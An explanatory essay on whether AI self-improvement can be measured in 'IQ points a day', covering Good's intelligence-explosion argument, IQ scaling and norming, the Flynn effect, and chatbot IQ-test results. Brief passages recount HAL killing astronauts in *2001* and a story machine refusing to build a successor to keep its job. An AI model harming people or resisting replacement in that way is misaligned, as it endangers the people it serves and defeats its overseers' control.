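# How fast can AI capability grow, and can the growth be counted in IQ points?

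## The fictional claim and the idea behind it

In a familiar kind of science fiction, a machine begins to improve itself and gains hundreds of IQ points a day. IQ (intelligence quotient) ranks a person among others of the same age, with 100 as the average. This claim is a popular version of a serious idea, the intelligence explosion, in which machines that are good at designing machines keep speeding up their own progress. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea between 1959 and 1965. It has become a practical matter now that AI companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

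"Hundreds of IQ points a day" combines a scale (the IQ point), a rate (hundreds a day) and a mechanism (whatever makes the machine smarter, usually its own work on itself). Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right. A machine might improve very quickly in ways that can't be measured in IQ points, or it might improve itself, as in the stories, but slowly. Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, provides evidence about the scale, and the record of AI test results provides evidence about the rate. Evidence about the mechanism comes from mathematical models, experiments and studies of how AI companies work.

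### Numbers in fiction

Writers can portray a formidable machine without measuring it. HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shaped the public's picture of thinking machines by refusing to cooperate with the astronauts and turning off their life support, as Stone recounts in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (2025). A few well-known works do give a growing mind an IQ, and in some of them readers can work out how fast it grows.

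Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* has the clearest figures, though its subject is human. Charlie Gordon, a man with an IQ of 68, undergoes experimental brain surgery. In the 1966 novel, his IQ reaches 185 within three months, a gain of 117 points, or about 1.3 a day. In the shorter 1959 version, his IQ triples, which would bring it to 204. His rise and fall together take about five months, so he again gains something like one or two points a day during the rise. Both rates are roughly a hundred times slower than the claim requires.

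"The Nth Degree", a 1991 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, comes much closer. After an encounter with an alien probe, the awkward engineer Reginald Barclay becomes the most advanced human being who has ever lived and estimates his own IQ at between 1200 and 1450, according to the episode's entry in Memory Alpha, a fan encyclopedia. The entry doesn't give his earlier IQ, and the timing is loose. In the recap on TV Tropes, a website about storytelling devices, his colleagues notice the change "the next morning". Calculating a rate therefore requires guessing both his starting IQ and how long the change took. Suppose he started at 100. He gained 1,100 to 1,350 points a day if the change took one day, about 370 to 450 if it took three days, and about 160 to 190 if it took a week. The length of time affects the rate far more than the starting IQ does, since starting 30 points higher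 would take only 30 off a gain of more than a thousand. The result is good only to an order of magnitude, but it is the right order of magnitude for "hundreds a day".

Barclay is also human, at least to begin with. The machine among these characters is Holly, the ship's computer in the British sitcom *Red Dwarf*, who introduces himself with an IQ of 6000, "the same IQ as 6000 PE teachers", a line quoted on the fan wiki page *Holly*. The joke adds IQs together like weights, one point per teacher. In a 1991 episode Holly, by then played as a woman, regains her lost genius, according to the official guide, Red Dwarf's *White Hole*. Theme Ontology's *White Hole*, a catalog entry on the episode, gives her new IQ as 12,368. The increase cuts her remaining run-time to minutes, and she promptly switches herself off. Her IQ rises in a single jump, so the speed of growth depends on whether the rise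 is divided by a day, an hour or a minute, and the plot gives no reason to choose one.

None of the accounts of these works gives a daily rate. The claim is best treated as a type, in which a machine like Holly improves at a pace like Barclay's.

The mechanisms are not much like the claim either. Surgeons raise Charlie's intelligence, a probe raises Barclay's, and Holly regains the intelligence she once had. But two of the plots are relevant to the serious idea, because in each an improved mind works on the means of its own improvement. Charlie, at his cleverest, researches the procedure that changed him and discovers the flaw that will undo it. Barclay, frustrated by the slowness of the ship's computer, builds an interface between it and his own mind. According to the Tor.com episode review *Star Trek* (2012), most of his higher mental functions then sit in the computer core, and he cannot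 move them back because his brain could no longer hold them.

### Good's argument

Good thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He had worked on early computer designs with Alan Turing, who had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes that remark in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good added a particular way for this to happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

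The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up only a few sentences, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
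4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that machine design is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed every doctor and every composer but had no talent for engineering would change medicine and music without making the next machine arrive any sooner. If the machine is also better than people at designing machines, its designs can improve the machines that do the designing. The premise is hard to deny given Good's definition, which covers all intellectual activities. But it leaves out the equipment, testing and time needed to turn a design into a working machine, and superior thinking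 shortens some parts of that process more than others.

The last step is less secure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good implicitly assumed that the process repeats, with each system creating the next. Repetition alone does not make an explosion. If each generation's gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Good needed the gains to hold up from one generation to the next, and he offered no argument that they would. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observes that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the point in dispute, which is whether a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can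 design.

Good had a reason to think that the step from ordinary to extraordinary machines would be short. A speaker on British television had said that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave a longer version of this reasoning in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to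 design a larger and far more economical one. Good's argument, which he presented as a guess about costs, treats human intelligence as a narrow band that a builder would cross almost immediately after reaching it.

Good also answered an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself, gradually and "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. His intelligence explosion could therefore happen through successor machines or through changes to a single machine.

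He did not think the outcome was certain, either. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and similar work, though he bet against it. In a note he considered whether a brain with too many neurons might run into organizational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. An editor of the book added in brackets at the end that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

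Good gave no growth rate or IQ figure. The nearest he came to a rate was the remark that pressing problems, such as those of medicine, "would make giant strides every month", which describes progress in science, not in the machine's intelligence. By "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened before in any science. He did estimate when someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that it would happen within the twentieth century. No one built one in that time, but this does not affect his argument, which is about what follows once such a machine exists.

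### Self-improvement, explosion and the missing number

Good's term now covers two things that need separate names. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that the pace of progress keeps rising. A "software" intelligence explosion happens without added chips or staff.

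The gains from recursive self-improvement may explode, multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount, or quickly fizzle out. Ord uses the term broadly. It covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, as well as systems that edit their own files and systems that build entirely new ones. By this definition, the process has already begun. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of new AI systems. The dispute is over whether this process will lead to an explosion.

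Yudkowsky also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy doubles in months, but no mind is smarter than an existing person. Very fast growth therefore doesn't prove that Good's mechanism is at work.

Knowing the mechanism does not give the rate either. Yudkowsky illustrates the kind of calculation needed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of those neutrons emerged after a delay, and because the reaction needed them to keep growing, its intensity doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same factor of 1.0006 alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200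 times as fast. Yudkowsky cautions that uranium is not a model of a mind, but the arithmetic still applies. The speed of a self-reinforcing process depends on how much each cycle adds and how long a cycle takes, and Good's argument specifies neither.

By these definitions, the fictional number describes steady growth rather than an explosion, in which the daily gain would itself increase. Suppose that IQ points could be taken at face value and that a machine started at 100 and gained 300 a day. After a year it would be at 109,600, but it would have gained the same 300 points on the last day as on the first, and its daily growth rate would have fallen from 300 percent to less than 0.3 percent.

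The scale itself is a deeper problem, since an IQ score is a person's rank among people and has no defined meaning thousands of points above the average. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also argues that a machine's excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad ability beyond that kind of task. These are good reasons to discard "hundreds of IQ points a day", but not to expect slow progress. IQ appears nowhere in Good's premises, so discarding it makes them neither stronger nor weaker, and a machine could rapidly get better at designing its successors without anyone being able to state its IQ. Researchers who model the process mostly do without a measure of intelligence. Ord notes that recent models often track computational efficiency, the amount of work an AI system gets out of a given quantity of computing power, which avoids what he calls the "extremely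 thorny issues" of measuring intelligence. The drawback, in his view, is that such models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labor, and that nobody has yet properly modeled an explosion of intelligence itself.

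## What an IQ point means for people

An IQ test awards points for correct answers and quick work, but the total is meaningful only in comparison with other people's. Test publishers therefore give each new test to a norm group, a sample of people whose scores fix what each IQ value means. For the current American edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, the publisher tested a norm group of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the group had 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70, with sex, ethnicity, education and region in close to census proportions.

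The overall score draws on seven subtests, including defining words, copying patterns with blocks and putting digits in order. An examiner adds up the points on each subtest to get a raw score, then uses a table for the person's age to convert it to a scaled score. The average scaled score is 10, and 3 points make one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Age changes the scaled score a good deal. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) contains tables for very able children who take the Wechsler children's test, the WISC-V. A raw score of 52 on the block patterns earns a scaled score of 24 for a child who has just turned six, 22 at eight and 19 at eleven.

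The examiner then adds up the scaled scores and converts the sum to an IQ. The formula behind the conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the person's distance from the average for that age, in standard deviations. Publishers arrange the conversion so that scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, which ties every z to a rank. Someone who outscores 84 percent of people the same age has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115, and someone who outscores 98 percent has a z of 2 and an IQ of 130. The child in a sample *WISC-V Score Report* has scaled scores that add up to 67, a little under the average of 70. That gives an IQ of 97, at the 42nd percentile, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 91 to 103. A change of two or three points from one test to the next may therefore be nothing but error.

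Psychologists call this modern score a deviation IQ. It replaced the ratio IQ, which divides a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplies by 100. A four-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 250. The method doesn't work for adults, because average performance stops rising with age, and a 40-year-old would have to perform like the average 80-year-old to score 200. Many of the very large IQs in stories about child prodigies are ratio IQs, which measure how far ahead of schedule a child was. A ratio IQ of 200 is far less rare than a deviation IQ of 200 would be.

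### How high the scale goes

The normal curve gives the rarity of any deviation IQ.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average (z) | Share of people at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10^40 |

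About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the highest rank anyone can expect to hold is about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, an IQ of 195. IQ compares people of the same age, however, and among 130 million people born in the same year, the top rank is about 185. An IQ of 200 is a rank of one in 76 billion, which would require the population of about nine Earths, and an IQ of 300 would require about 10^40 people. Nobody has scores like these, and no test publisher could ever assemble the norm group needed to give them meaning. A machine that started at 100 and gained 300 points would need a rank of about one in 10^88 by the second day.

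A rank also doesn't reflect the size of a lead. Someone who could solve in an afternoon every problem that had defeated the rest of humanity would rank first out of 8.2 billion people, with an IQ of about 195. Someone barely better than the runner-up would have the same rank and the same IQ. Far beyond the human range, IQ becomes hard to measure and also stops increasing with ability.

On real tests, the evidence ends at much lower scores. In a norm group of 2,020 people, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149, and within an age band of 180 people it corresponds to about 138. Publishers derive higher scores by extending the normal curve beyond the people they have tested. The chart in the WISC-V report stops at 160. After requests from the National Association for Gifted Children, Raiford and colleagues raised the maximum subtest score from 19 to 28 and the maximum composite score,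 which combines several subtests, to 210. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm group had reached 150 on any composite.

The extension helped a little. When Raiford and colleagues tried it on 108 highly gifted children, 43 percent got a higher full-scale IQ, but the group's average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3 and its highest score from 156 to 162. Nobody came near 210, a score that about one person in nine trillion would reach on the normal curve. The upper scores also depend on very few questions. For a child who has just turned eleven, a raw score of 52 on the block patterns earns a subtest score of 19, and a raw score of 58, the highest in the table, earns a 27. Those six extra raw points raise the subtest score by the equivalent of 40 IQ points. A harder test can raise the ceiling, which is why the publisher, Pearson, suggests the adult test for very able 16-year-olds in *Test framework,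 revision goals, and general practice issues*. But norming a harder test still requires people who can pass the harder questions.

### Whether the points are equal

Stories about superhuman minds often multiply IQs. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, worked out when such arithmetic makes sense by asking how far one can change the numbers on a scale without spoiling it:

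- An ordinal scale gives only an order, as the hardness scale for minerals does. Any new numbers will do if they keep the order.
- An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also has equal steps. One can change the size of the unit and move the zero, but nothing else.
- A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero as well, so only the unit can change.

"Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. IQ has no true zero either. Publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, but they could have chosen 500 and 100. Two people who now score 75 and 150 would then score 333 and 833, and the ratio of their scores would rise from 2 to 2.5 though neither person had changed. For the same reason, the tripling of Charlie Gordon's IQ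 in *Flowers for Algernon* does not mean that he became three times as intelligent.

A rate such as "hundreds of points a day" requires equal steps between points, though not a true zero. Otherwise a ten-point gain near 100 is a different amount of improvement from a ten-point gain near 150, and the two can't meaningfully be added. Psychologists disagree about whether IQ has equal steps. RIOT IQ (2025), a company that sells an IQ test, treats a ten-point gap as the same difference in intelligence at different places on the scale. Stevens, more cautiously, described intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and thought averaging their scores was strictly improper, though often fruitful. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval scales with a question mark.

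The doubt comes from the way publishers make the score. If the organizers of a race threw away the finishing times, kept the order, and spread the runners along a bell curve, one 15-point gap might stand for four seconds and another for four minutes. The gaps would be equal in standard deviations by construction, but nobody could tell whether they were equal in speed. Runners can be timed again, but we have no comparable way to measure intelligence.

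The Australian psychologist Joel Michell makes the deeper objection that intelligence may not be a quantity. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012), he notes that Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, denied that it measured intelligence. Binet thought it sorted people into "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Michell gives the example of a mathematics test with questions of rising difficulty. Each harder question requires further knowledge or a new method, and these differ in kind. The questions have an order, but it makes no sense to ask whether the step from the first to the second is as big as the step from the second to the third. If abilities are like this, no test, however good, can measure them on an interval scale.

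Michell complains that psychologists assumed, without checking, that mental abilities are not like this. He doesn't claim to have shown that all of them are. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he points out that the mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions for a quantity in 1901, three years before the paper usually taken as the start of psychometrics, and that psychologists still rarely learn them. One check Michell favors is called double cancellation. Let a, b and c be the abilities of three people, and x, y and z the easiness of three questions, and suppose that ability and easiness add up to performance. If a + y is at least b + x, and b + z is at least c + y, then a + z must be at least c + x, because b and y cancel when the two inequalities are added. If the answers break this rule, and error doesn't explain it, ability and easiness do not simply add.

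Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept much of this for the older theory of test scores, which they agree is practically untestable, and for the common habit of adding up correct answers and calling the total a measurement. They defend item response theory, which models the chance that a given person answers a given question correctly. The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets that chance at

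P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^–(ability – difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 for every person and question, so equal steps in ability have a definite meaning. The model can also be wrong, for example if clever people find one question harder than another while everyone else finds it easier. Borsboom and Mellenbergh note that psychologists often reject such models because people's answers don't fit them.

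They concede that a good fit doesn't prove that the ability is a quantity. Any test of the model also tests its other assumptions, including the exact shape of the curve and the idea that only one ability is at work, but they consider this normal because no science tests its hypotheses one at a time. Michell replied that the claim to measure then depends entirely on the model's weakest part, its assumption about errors. Without errors, each person would pass every question up to some level and fail every question above it, and the results would show only an order. The Rasch model gets its distances from how often people miss questions that should be easy for them or pass ones that should be hard, so the distances mean nothing if these errors don't follow the assumed pattern.

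Borsboom and Mellenbergh are more convincing about scientific practice, since testing a hypothesis together with others is still testing it. But their defense does little to support the IQ point. A Rasch unit is defined by the odds of passing a question, while an IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation in a norm group, so equal steps on one scale need not be equal on the other. Rasch units also require questions that test takers sometimes pass and sometimes fail, which is why researchers can use similar models on AI benchmarks but not on imaginary minds.

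### What the score is good for

IQ is still useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, g. Because of this pattern, a person's score on a vocabulary test helps predict how well they will copy block patterns, and a composite of several subtests is a better predictor than any one of them.

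A single underlying capacity may produce these correlations. According to a rival theory, mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, which produces the correlations without a common cause. In either case, g summarizes differences among people, and the correlations need not hold for anything else. A pocket calculator, for example, outperforms people at arithmetic but can't define a word.

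IQ scores predict school achievement fairly well, and job performance and income less closely. Pearson says it based the WAIS-5 score on seven subtests instead of ten partly because the seven are more closely related to g and better predict outcomes such as achievement and memory. American clinicians diagnose intellectual disability partly from an IQ about two standard deviations below average, and since a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that diagnosis can save a defendant from execution. Michell himself grants that most practical decisions need only the order in which a test ranks people, not equal steps between scores. Hardly any of these decisions concern scores above 160.

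### How fast scores have risen

Psychologists have closely studied the Flynn effect, named after the researcher James Flynn. It is the rise in average IQ test performance from one generation to the next. Scores in the United States have risen by about 3 points a decade for roughly a century, and Winter and colleagues cite gains of 7 or 8 points a decade in some other countries.

Average scores don't show the rise, because publishers reset the average to 100 each time they norm a test again. Researchers measure it by giving the same people an old and a new edition, or by giving the same edition to successive generations. Old norms give people higher scores than current norms would. Winter and colleagues put the error at about 5 points for the previous adult edition, which the publisher normed in 2007 and 2008. Lawyers in death penalty cases argue over corrections of that size.

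The Flynn effect's three points a decade is about 0.0008 points a day. A machine that gained 300 points a day would be improving about 365,000 times as fast, and a gain of 300 points at the Flynn rate would take a thousand years. Even this comparison makes the fictional number seem more meaningful than it is, because the Flynn effect is a difference between the average scores of two generations, both well within the range that tests cover, rather than a gain by a single mind.

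The effect may also be fading. Winter and colleagues analyzed two studies, one of 186 people who took both of the latest adult editions and one of 98 people aged 16. In both, the difference came to 1.2 points a decade instead of the expected 3. The samples were small, the pandemic fell between the two normings, and the result doesn't extend to younger children. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes stagnation and reversals in several countries.

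Researchers still dispute what the rise in IQ scores reflects. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, followed 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested between the ages of 7 and 15. The testing ran from 1957 to 1999 and used three successive editions of the Wechsler children's test. Full-scale IQ rose by 3.05 points a decade. A rise in g, the general factor, would by itself have raised each subtest in proportion to how closely it reflects g, but the gains on eight of the eleven subtests were out of proportion. Coding, a speed test in which children match symbols to a key, rose by the equivalent of about 5 IQ points a decade, while Vocabulary showed no significant rise. The model with a single general factor fitted the data rather poorly, so the overall rise is more certain than the subtest results. In Austria, Andrzejewski and colleagues found that scores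 rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among subtests, which are the evidence for g, weakened.

Some psychologists conclude that the gains are "hollow": people have become better at certain tests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reject this, partly because they don't accept that g and intelligence are the same thing. They also point out that nobody calls the damage from iodine deficiency or brain injuries hollow, even though it lowers some abilities more than others in a pattern that doesn't match how strongly each ability is related to g.

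## What happened when AI systems took IQ tests

AI systems' scores on IQ-style tests have risen more than a hundred times as fast as people's scores did during the Flynn effect. As with people, it isn't clear whether higher scores mean more intelligence. It's also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

### Pattern puzzles for chatbots

The most widely quoted scores come from Tracking AI, a website where Maxim Lott posts chatbots' results on the online test of Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society. The test has 35 visual pattern puzzles. According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, it may get the same question up to ten times, and its latest answer counts.

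The Mensa questions are online and may be in a model's training data, so Lott wrote a second set and kept it off the internet. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, answered 25 of the public questions correctly and outscored about nine people in ten. It kept its lead over other models on the new questions, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Its successor, o3, scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 but 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

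Newer models have reached the same score on the unpublished questions that o3 got on the public ones. In July 2026, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* reported scores of 136 for several versions of GPT-5.6 and 130 for Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable. About one person in 120 scores 136 or more. GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 150 on the public questions in April, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*.

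It's hard to tell how much of the gap between the two tests comes from training on the public questions, because CryptoSlate describes the unpublished test as harder and outsiders can't check how well Lott matched its scores to the human scale. But the rise on questions that were never online can't come from memorized answers.

The form of a question can make a bigger difference than whether it is public. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists results on the public test from April 2026, including these:

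| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 probably came from a fault in the test run. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that the model with this score also had the highest score on the unpublished test, 130, though it calls the model GPT-5.5 Pro, apparently by mistake. Even so, the website that gave the 73 also gave the same model 145 and 150, all within about a month, so any single figure from it could be wrong by dozens of points.

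### The Wechsler test

The Mensa puzzles cover only one kind of reasoning. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) came closer to a clinical examination. They gave ten models the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test, the predecessor of the WAIS-5, as written prompts and images. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The models couldn't arrange blocks or copy symbols against the clock, so the researchers left those subtests out. Without a score for processing speed, they couldn't calculate a full-scale IQ for any model.

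The models did much better on memory and verbal tests than on perceptual ones. Most models beat 99.5 percent of people on working memory, which involves tasks such as repeating digits backward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension. Six models could process images and also took the perceptual tests. Five of them scored below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, at the 10th percentile.

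The verbal scores also did not rank the models by capability. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 143, above the later and more capable GPT-4 Turbo (136) and GPT-4o (141). The test could not distinguish between models this close to the top of its scale.

In 2024, nearly all the models fell below the 1st percentile on visual pattern puzzles, but by April 2026 several scored above 130 on Mensa's picture puzzles. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, found that abilities were still uneven, but that the strong and weak areas had changed. They built the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 questions in nine subtests modeled largely on the Wechsler test, and gave it to six of Google's Gemini models. The odds of a correct answer were over 50 times as high for the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as for the oldest, Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the older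 model had an even chance of answering a question correctly, the newer one would get it right about 98 percent of the time.

The gains varied widely by subtest. In one set of puzzles, the models had to work out which shapes would balance a scale. They came close to mastering these puzzles in words but improved much more slowly on the same kind of puzzle in pictures. They made even less progress at noticing what was missing from a scene. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in the models' design, but say a shortage of visual training data could also be responsible.

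### Turning the scores into a daily rate

Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, collected the top scores from Tracking AI between May 2024 and September 2025. On the unpublished questions, the top score rose from about 70 to about 125 in roughly 490 days, or 0.11 points a day. On the public questions, it rose from about 80 to about 140, which is nearly the same rate. At 0.11 points a day, a gain of 300 points would take a little over seven years, so a machine that gained 300 points a day would be improving about 2,700 times as fast.

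Even 0.11 points a day is not a safe estimate of how fast AI was improving, because it depends heavily on the dates chosen. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the top unpublished score rose only from about 125 to 136, or 0.04 points a day. That could mean AI progress slowed by two-thirds, but the test may have had too few hard questions left to measure further gains. Jaš and Gams extended their trend lines a year ahead, to 140 on the unpublished test by June 2026 and 160 on the public one by May. The first forecast was close, but the second was at least ten points too high, judging by the April results.

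The rate also depends on how results are converted to IQ points. The website AI IQ, created by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, estimates models' IQs without giving them an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains that the site takes models' results on 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic subjects, and converts each result to an IQ with a curve that Shea calibrated by hand. On this scale, the best models rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026, or 0.07 points a day. Steeper curves would have produced a faster rise from the same answers.

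No single model gained these points either. The series follows whichever model was best at the time, and the models came from different companies. The daily figure also assumes that the step from 70 to 85 is equal to the step from 110 to 125, but even for people it is doubtful that equal steps on the IQ scale are equal differences in ability.

### Whether equal scores mean equal abilities

An IQ is a rank within a norm group, and a machine doesn't belong to one. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had to choose an age for their models before they could look up scores. They chose 25 to 29, though nothing about a language model makes that the right age range.

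AI test scores can be scaled against a norm group of machines, as the AIQ Benchmark does with models, but it is hard to decide which machines to count. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) collected test results from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 3,862 entries, many of them near copies of one another. They kept 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, depending on how they defined a duplicate. Their findings were much the same in all three samples, but a model's rank within a norm group like this could change whenever someone uploaded another thousand variants. The score would also no longer be a comparison with people.

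Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that intelligence and personality test scores lose their usual meaning outside the population on which psychologists calibrated the tests, unless someone shows that the test works in the same way there. They compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but if it showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

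Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. For a single question, Sühr and colleagues write the score X as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability that the test is supposed to measure, λ is how strongly the answer depends on that ability, α is the score someone would get with an ability of zero, and ε is random error. A test is invariant if a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chance of each possible score. If α or λ differs between people and machines, then equal scores can reflect unequal abilities. Researchers check by estimating these values separately for each group and comparing them.

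Invariance might fail, for example, when the task is repeating digits backward. A person has to hold the digits in mind while rearranging them, and people who do this well tend to reason well too. A language model has the whole list in its input throughout, so a perfect score may reveal very little about its reasoning. In the equation, λ would be large for people and close to zero for the model.

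The worked example in *Position* is a personality test, so it doesn't prove that IQ tests fail the check, but the Wechsler results give good reason to expect that they would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64 points higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning. If the two abilities were correlated at 0.5, which is typical of mental tests in people, only about one person in 100,000 would have a verbal lead that large. An average of the two scores would describe almost nothing about the model. Critics of AI IQ make the same complaint about newer systems. One critic quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the top of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while failing half the time on ClockBench, a clock-reading test.

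Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac analyzed scores downloaded in March 2024 from 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the results fitted a general factor much like Spearman's g. This is good evidence that a single number can summarize how language models differ on tests of this kind.

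This result is weaker evidence that the number measures intelligence. The models ranged from small to very large, and larger ones scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. A sample of people aged 3 to 30 would also show very high correlations, because nearly every ability grows with age. IQ compares people of the same age partly for that reason. The 12 tests were also all in text, so they left out the picture tasks on which models did worst. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

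Using unpublished questions only partly addresses the concern that models memorize answers, because a model can still learn how a type of puzzle works from thousands of similar ones. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that you can never tell from a correct answer whether the method behind it was general or specific to the test. GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time of its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so Roitblat's further claim that such models can't solve problems whose answers nobody knows is out of date. The point about correct answers still holds, and it applies to people too, but for people psychologists also have a century of evidence about what else high scorers tend to do well.

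Sühr and colleagues seem right to accept that comparing models with people on the same questions can be informative. A score of 136 on unpublished puzzles shows that a model solves those puzzles better than about 99 percent of people. But it doesn't support the predictions about school, work or other mental tasks that psychologists would make for a person with the same score.

Even as a measure of puzzle solving, an IQ test can't register improvement beyond its maximum score. Several of the models in the Wechsler studies reached the maximum working memory score of 150, and a model can't do better than 35 correct answers on the Mensa test. The AIQ Benchmark raises the ceiling by using strings of up to 1,600 digits or letters, compared with eight or nine on the Wechsler test. But its 184 vocabulary questions got no harder for the models as the words became rarer, so questions that get steadily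 harder for people don't necessarily get harder for models.

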